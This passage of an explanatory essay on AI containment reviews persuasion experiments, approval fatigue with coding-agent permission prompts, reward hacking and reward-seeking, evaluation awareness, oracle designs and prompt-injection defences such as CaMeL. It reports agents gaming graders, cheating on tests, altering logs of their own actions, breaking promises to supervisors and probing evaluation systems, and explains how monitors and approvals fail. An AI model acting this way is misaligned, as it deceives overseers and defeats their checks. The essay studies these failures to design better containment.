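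Chalmers concluded that developers should stop information from leaking in as well as out, so that the system learns as little as possible about humans. Developers gave up that protection when they began to train models on human writing. Chalmers still thought an imperfect box was worth having for earlier, less capable systems, which researchers could observe for a time without handing over control. Today's models are such systems, and researchers can measure how persuasive they are.

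### Opinions, quiz answers and donations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 online, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

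Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information rather than an ordinary human. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a person. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did better with the information than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected comparison is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

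A much larger study suggests that personal details matter little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points. Giving models information about the participant added 0.4 points on average. Instructing models to offer facts and evidence added more than any other strategy, but only 62% of the GPT-4o version's claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Babcock and colleagues wanted to withhold from an AI anything it could use to manipulate the staff. That is still sensible, but these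 results suggest that it would remove only a small part of a model's influence.

Comparing an AI with ordinary members of the public is a weak test of its persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates among 12,988 people and reports a larger effect for the chatbots, but the advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds and could not answer questions. In the fairest comparison so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited strong human persuaders, offered prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance. The table gives the AI's lead on the 100-point scale.

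| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 |

In the last comparison, the AI wrote about 55 words per reply instead of 294 and took a minute and a half instead of under a second. Its lead over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a conversation. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

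The same researchers also tested whether the AI could change behaviour, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2. That decline is less reassuring for containment than for elections, because an administrator can open a network port while still persuaded.

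In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion with quiz questions, which unlike political opinions have correct answers. They recruited 1,242 people, paid quiz takers for correct answers, and paid human persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with the paid humans. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with the humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers.

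Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by about one point per question. Quiz takers who had confidently seen through one false argument followed Claude less often afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what this learning depends on. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser, which for some participants was always wrong. They followed this adviser 21% of the time if they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Participants who didn't see the correct answers followed an adviser that had always been right no more often.

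### How far is this from an access decision?

None of these experiments put a trained operator in front of a system that was asking for access. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and participants had little reason to resist. Moving a slider by ten points had no consequences for them, and where money was involved, it was only a pound. An operator may have had training, works under a policy, and can expect questions, or even lose a job, if something goes wrong. Nobody has a sound way to convert an average opinion shift of 12 points into the probability that an AI could persuade an operator to grant it access.

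Some differences make the operator's position worse, though. He may work with the same system for months, and it will have been right most of the time. He often knows less about the subject than it does. Most importantly, he may never find out whether its advice was correct. If he opens port 22 and the backups start working, he learns that opening the port helped, but not whether a safer fix existed. In this respect, he is more like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who saw no answers than those who did.

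The 2026 incidents include one real case of a model trying hard to persuade someone with the power to approve something. That person, the GitHub maintainer, refused, but one refusal can't show how often others would give in. The experiments show that current models can change what many people believe or answer within minutes, including toward false beliefs and wrong answers. No one has measured how often that would lead an operator to approve something they shouldn't.

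### Approval without persuasion

The evidence is better for programmers who decide whether an agent may run a command. Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it ran commands, changed files or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same thing among users of Cursor, a competing product.

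The 93% approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve most of them. Measuring attention requires including a request that users should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

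The testers were probably less careful because they were working in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is too large for either point to fully explain. The dangerous command got through without anyone arguing for it, because it arrived in the same form as dozens of harmless ones, from a tool the testers were busy using.

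People do scrutinise some decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up rarely and concern something the user cares about, while a request to run one more command interrupts their work. Many users remove these interruptions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. About half of those who use the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

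As people gain experience with an AI agent, they approve its actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often. Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users have largely stopped checking each step beforehand and instead watch for signs that the agent is going wrong.

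Relying on the user to notice problems and interrupt the agent is reasonable for ordinary programming, because most mistakes in code are easy to undo. It is a poor way to contain an agent, because problems get harder to notice as agents write longer commands or work in groups, and an interruption can't bring back a file that has already left the machine. An automated check doesn't get tired, but what it reads can mislead it too.

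### Protecting operators, and what it costs

The most serious reply to the AI-box argument is that AI operators needn't rely on one employee's strength of character, just as organisations that guard money, drugs or weapons don't.

An organisation can settle in advance who may widen a system's access and on what evidence, so that a persuasive argument later makes no difference. In the strictest version, nobody can make an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run something unprotected. The first version of Claude Cowork instead ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could give it more access. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic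 therefore moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept the code that the agent runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

Rigid rules also block requests that deserve approval. If the backups really are failing because port 22 is closed, there will be no backups until the procedure is finished. Staff who find a procedure too slow tend to look for ways around it, as Claude Code's users did. A fixed procedure therefore works best for rare and serious decisions, where people will put up with the delay.

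Two-person approval may be weaker than it looks. If each reviewer independently approves a dangerous request with probability *p*, both approve it with probability *p*². If *p* is 1%, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But if each reviewer is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, about three-quarters get through. The reviewers are also unlikely to be independent, since both read the same report and the second may relax on seeing that a colleague has approved it. Keeping the second reviewer out of the conversation and unaware of the first one's verdict helps. Two-person approval also doubles the staff time for every decision, which again limits the method to a small number of important ones.

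A third option is to forbid free conversation with a system that nobody has reason to trust. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The written message therefore kept roughly two-thirds of the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed in 2026, an effect of around 14 points fell by about 4. These results suggest that forbidding conversation would reduce a system's influence, but an administrator who receives only a daily report would still be exposed to most of it. The administrator also couldn't ask why the agent thinks the port is the problem, and experts often discover bad advice by asking follow-up questions. Restricting the system to a few fixed answers would reduce its influence much further, but would make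 it correspondingly less useful.

Training operators to resist persuasion takes less effort. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model going through its training, and persuasive AI then succeeded with them less often across three scenarios. Such training is worth doing, but it only makes persuasion less likely to succeed. It is also unlikely to help much when an operator is facing the fiftieth permission request of the day.

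The most direct answer to the argument is to give the decision to people who never read what the system wrote. The administrator could pass on only that the agent has reported a backup problem. A network engineer who hasn't seen the report would then run a backup, look at the error and decide what to change. The agent's explanation has no effect on the engineer, however well written it is. The engineer's work also provides an independent check on whether the agent's advice was right, which the misled participants in the experiments lacked.

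The separation is easy to lose, because an administrator who adds "it says we need port 22 open" has passed the system's argument on to the engineer. Even a bare report of a problem influences what the engineer looks at. The engineer also has to be able to investigate without the system's help, which takes perhaps an hour for a failed backup but, for work beyond the staff's abilities, would mean hiring the experts the system was supposed to replace.

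## What happens when an AI optimises against its evaluator?

A network engineer can run a test backup without reading the agent's report, so the report's wording can't influence the result. But an evaluator, human or automated, has to read a report to score it, so the score depends on what the report contains. If some phrase makes a weak report look strong, an agent can include it.

An operator can still protect part of the evaluation by running the evaluator on a separate machine and giving the agent no permission to read the evaluator's code or change the recorded score. These syntactic controls are worth having because they stop the agent from simply setting its own score. But the evaluator needs to receive the agent's work in order to assess it, so the operator can't keep that channel closed the way they can keep port 22 closed.

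This matters for containment because developers use evaluators' verdicts to train models, to decide whether a model is safe to release, and to decide how much access it should get. An evaluator's mistakes can therefore shape how a model behaves and also hide that behaviour from the people who rely on the evaluation.

### Selection, faulty tests and reward-seeking

People often run together three processes that require quite different things of a model.

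Of the ways a model can come to optimise against its evaluator, selection requires the least from the model. In training, a developer has the model produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the kinds that scored well more likely. If the evaluator slightly overrates confident reports, the model's reports become more confident. The model needs no information about the evaluator for this to happen, just as moths came to match tree bark without knowing anything about birds.

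Reward hacking is when an AI exploits a faulty test to get a high score in a way the test's designer did not intend. OpenAI found an example in the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. An agent can learn a trick like this without any general tendency to pursue its score.

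Reward-seeking is broader than a single trick or a habit acquired through selection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (an automated evaluator) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model would write different reports if it learned that the grader's preferences had changed, while a model with only the trick or the habit would carry on as before.

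A more accurate evaluator reduces the harm from selection, and patching a test closes a particular loophole. Neither removes reward-seeking, because a model that produces whatever the grader rewards also scores well when the grader is accurate.

### What picking the best does to quality

Selection is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 versions of the server report, an evaluator scores each one, and the administrator receives the version with the highest score. Let

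score = true quality + error,

where the error is whatever raises or lowers the score without making the report better or worse, such as a reassuring tone. Assume that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

The scores then have variance 2, which means a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. To find how much of this is quality, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With means of zero, the expected quality of a report with score s is

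s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the variances are equal, so half of the winning score is quality, about 2.29, and the rest is error. A perfect evaluator would have picked a report with a quality of about 3.24.

This evaluator is unbiased, so its errors cancel out across all 1,000 reports. The exaggeration comes entirely from picking the highest score, because a report is more likely to win if the evaluator happened to overrate it. Selection still helped, since a random report would have had a quality of 0 on average. But anyone who took the winning score at face value would think the report twice as good as it is. The same calculation applies to a safety monitor if the score measures how harmless a message looks.

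A noisier evaluator produces higher top scores, so a very high top score can be a sign of a bad evaluator. If the variance of the errors is 4 instead of 1, the winning score rises to about 7.25, while the winner's actual quality falls to 1.45.

A second evaluator with independent errors would, on average, give the winning report the correct score of 2.29. This holds if the operator uses the second evaluator only to check the result. If the agent keeps redrafting until the report also passes the second evaluator, selection starts to favour drafts that the second evaluator overrates as well.

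### Rare but enormous errors

In this model, more selection never does harm, because expected quality always rises with the score. This result depends on how rare large errors are. Under the normal distribution, an error ten times the usual size practically never occurs. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare, but far more common than under the normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in true quality, even if its training penalises it for moving far from the original model. An enormous score then most likely comes from one enormous error, since work of that quality would be much rarer. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best model under the same kind of penalty improves, and its quality can grow without limit.

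Suppose one report in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a fault in the evaluator that adds a huge bonus, and the bonuses vary so much that the report with the largest one always wins. The last column of the table gives the average quality of the winning report in this case.

| Reports drafted | Winning score, no fault | Its quality | Quality with a perfect evaluator | Quality if the evaluator has the fault |
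|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

With ten drafts, the fault hardly matters, and someone who tested the evaluator on a few dozen reports would probably never see it. With 10,000 drafts, a report that triggers the fault almost always gets the highest score, and on average it is no better than one picked at random. Nobody could tell this from the scores, which keep rising. Real systems can do worse than the table suggests, because the example assumes blind drafting. Training makes whatever triggered the fault more common, and an agent that notices the fault can exploit it deliberately.

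### Reward models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The danger is that the reward model's score stops being a good measure of what people prefer once it becomes a target, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models.

To measure how far a reward model's scores drift from the truth, the researchers needed a true score for comparison, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They therefore used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

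When the method was to generate many answers and keep the best, a simple formula fitted the true score:

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data were more robust to optimisation.

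They point out that independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce this decline. Their main explanation is that optimisation pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar rise and fall for methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical precedent, but notes that they produced no explicit law for the effect of more training data.

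The 2022 results are dated in one important respect, because the models of the time were too weak to actively manipulate an evaluator. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could. The experiments also used a model in place of human judgment, so they did not cover cases in which people approve work that only looks right. The paper mentions one such case, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

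### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want. As long as they do, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer behave identically. A tester could tell the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else, but a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose whatever it predicts the tester wants to see.

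Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They generated thousands of fictitious articles, memos and transcripts stating that the grader rewards one style of programming and that users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how a model behaved. Any difference between the copies' coding styles then showed whether the grader's or the users' preference had more influence.

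They applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictitious EU law. The results changed little over training in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

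A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then received a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
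|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, so nearly all of the gap comes from those saying that it rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model was honest. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

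The researchers also checked the method on models they had each trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They then tried it on two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. Training that rewards a particular kind of cheating may make a model more attentive to graders in general.

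The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and on two of the four main task sets the rise was small or uncertain. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about released models. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders, and the honesty documents described situations much like the test. These problems make the individual percentages hard to interpret, but they are less serious for the comparison between the checkpoints, which were trained on the same documents and responded very differently.

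### A check that nobody had built

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, many of them facing impossible tasks, are an example from outside the laboratory. According to METR, within hours agents on the message board worked out the hidden strings they were supposed to retrieve, and they did so without exploiting anything. As far as METR could establish, they could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

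They didn't, because they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to satisfy or deceive this imagined scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, and this appeared to be the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30, the main motive appeared to be finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to separate. But the general finding agrees with the agents' messages to one another, which were largely about how the scorer worked.

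In this case, keeping the evaluator secret did not stop the agents from trying to optimise against it. They guessed how it worked and set out to test the guess. Their belief in the check deterred them somewhat, since it stopped them from submitting strings that would have passed, but it did not make them give up and report that the task was impossible.

Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks, or gave up on them, to get information about the scorer that other agents could use. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. METR found many agents reasoning about helping their "peers", which fits OpenAI's account that it had trained its models to collaborate.

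METR also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had slightly altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but a log is weaker evidence if the system it records can affect it.

### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is also an evaluator, and current models often suspect that they are taking one. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge a narrower question, whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. It did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

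The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects these figures and objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested is no problem for the evaluator if the model would behave the same way anyway, but the result is almost worthless if the model behaves well only because of that suspicion.

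Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. If every test counts, its true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them and we count only the other 40, the same record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Excluding all 960 is the most pessimistic way to count, but we can't tell how far it is from the truth without measuring how the model's suspicion affected its behaviour.

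The uncertainty has already led to disagreement about real results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the GitHub incident. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have been more aware of the evaluation.

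A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour look more innocent than it is. A model that attacks someone after reasoning that the person is simulated may seem merely confused. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran simulated versions of the task from AISI's incident. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

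Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it can miss this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

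### How much do bad tests explain?

Much of this behaviour has a more ordinary explanation than models plotting against their graders. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had trained the main model to persist.

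Training had also taught the agents bad habits. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible because a tool was missing or a connection failed. Agents that got round the obstacle by probing the surrounding system often received a reward, and this probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the main model. An agent trained this way will probably look for a way round the next impossible task, even if it has no lasting aim to deceive people. The agents directed their efforts almost entirely at automated checks, and both METR and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

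Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. By "cheating", AISI means breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope, not necessarily intending to deceive. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which suggests that the details of training matter more than raw ability. In AISI's most striking example, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. That test was also impossible, because of a misconfiguration.

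This explanation seems right for most of the cheating, but it fits less well with the promise-breaking experiment. Both copies of the late checkpoint faced the same task, which neither could complete honestly, so the task's impossibility cannot explain why one copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. Many of the July agents also wrote that their actions were outside the task's scope and carried on, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules.

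There is reason to distrust evaluators whether or not a model intends to cheat, because selection favours outputs that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. But the cause of the cheating affects what developers should do first. If most of it comes from faulty tests, repairing them will prevent a lot of cheating. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has seen, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

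Removing every impossible task would keep developers from seeing how agents respond to obstacles they regularly meet in deployment, such as missing files and closed ports. Developers could instead keep some impossible tasks on purpose and give full marks for reporting that the task can't be done. The grader would then have to check that the report is true, or agents would learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

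## Can the channels be narrowed until meaning stops mattering?

An agent that can only answer "done" or "can't be done" can still give a false answer, but it can't add a reassuring tone or plausible argument that might win over a grader. Designers have tried to extend this idea to whole systems by restricting either what a system can say or what its messages can cause. If the restrictions were tight enough, ordinary software could enforce them by checking a message's form, and nobody would have to judge its meaning.

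### Oracles that gain nothing from persuasion

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward will then give that answer. To prevent this, the paper proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, and a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose answers from a short list.

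Suppose an administrator asks a counterfactual oracle how many of next week's backups will fail. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down without a reward as soon as it answers, and only then shows the administrator the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits a week, counts the failed backups and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

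R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't, F is the true number of failures, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average, this rule gives the highest score for reporting the expected number of failures. An answer that manipulates the administrator earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when he reads it.

The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This is what an administrator wants from a warning because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks hope to stop the predictions from coming true.

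For other questions, the answer can be far from correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where publishing a prediction affected the profit. A company that would have made 6 with no published prediction made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. Under the simulation's formula, publishing a prediction of 10.5 would have led to a profit of 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have had an incentive to predict 10.5.

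The design only suits questions that a program can score automatically. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first oracle's answer, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

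A more basic weakness is that the guarantee concerns incentives, so it holds only for a system that pursues this reward and nothing else. Developers don't know how to ensure that training produces such a system. The o3 checkpoints that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied differed a good deal in how closely they followed their grader. A model that picked up another aim in training might still write a manipulative answer, even though it earned no reward for doing so.

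### Counting the bits

The low-bandwidth oracle depends less on what the system is trying to achieve. People write a list of permitted answers in advance and leave out any that might lead to its release. A choice among N answers carries at most log₂ N bits, so it is easy to calculate an upper limit on what the oracle can communicate:

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
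| One choice among 8 answers | 3 bits |
| 20 choices among 8 answers | 60 bits |
| A 500-word report | About 24,000 bits as stored text |

English is predictable, so the report contains much less information than the number of bits used to store it. But even at one bit per character, its about 3,000 characters carry 3,000 bits, 50 times as many as the 20 choices.

Sixty bits is still enough to leak a random ten-character password made of letters and digits. The calculation also has to include everything else the reader can observe. If the oracle can choose which second of a minute to reply in, the timing carries almost 6 more bits, about twice the 3 bits in a choice among 8 answers. The operator can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, much as Lampson proposed slowing programs down to control covert channels.

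Splitting a question between oracles can undo the limit. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If neither receives its reward until people have read the whole answer, each can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. A single oracle whose reward depends on a series of answers poses the same danger.

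A short list of allowed answers largely removes the risk of persuasion, because the oracle can output almost nothing. The operator also decides what each answer means before the system selects one.

### One bit can be enough

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether its next version is "safe to deploy". The answer is a single bit, but a false yes could put a dangerous model on millions of computers. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a program that asks whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. A one-bit yes can release a confidential document of any length.

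A channel's capacity limits how much a reader can learn from it, but not the consequences, which depend on what the reader will do in response to each answer. Strictly speaking, the low-bandwidth design already rules out the deployment question, since "yes" doesn't belong on a list of safe answers if it may be false. But this excludes many of the questions people most want to ask, because an answer is useful only if it could change a decision, and any answer that could do so can cause harm if it is wrong.

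The operator can decide in advance what each answer will lead to. Suppose the server agent has to report the backup as "succeeded" or "failed" and pick an error code from a list of 200, and ordinary software inserts these into a fixed sentence. The report then carries fewer than 9 bits and can't include a recommendation to open port 22. If the agent falsely reports a failure, an engineer wastes an hour on a test backup. A false "succeeded" is more serious, but restoring a file from the backup now and then would reveal it. However, the agent can't describe a fault that isn't on the list, and that may be the fault the administrator most needs to hear about.

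### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Most agents have to write e-mails and edit files, so they can't be limited to multiple-choice output. Their designers can instead restrict what a message can cause inside the system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

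They describe six patterns that apply this principle with varying strictness. In an action selector, the model matches a customer's request to one of a few fixed actions, such as showing the last order, and never reads what the action returns. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model examines each file in a folder and reports only whether it is an invoice, which makes each model in effect a one-bit oracle. An attacker can get a malicious file treated as an invoice, but could achieve the same result by sending an actual invoice.

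Other patterns let the agent do more by separating planning from reading. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to John, whose address is in some meeting notes that outsiders can edit.

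1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't see the notes or the calendar. It writes a short program:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find John's address", notes)
schedule = read_calendar("today")
send_email(address, schedule)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result without showing it to the planning model.
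3. A second model, the reader, finds the address in the notes. It has no tools, so all it can do is return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before the e-mail goes out, a policy that someone wrote in advance checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If an outsider adds a line to the notes telling the agent to delete the calendar, the line may fool the reader, but the reader cannot delete anything and the program contains no deletion step. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the planning model alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

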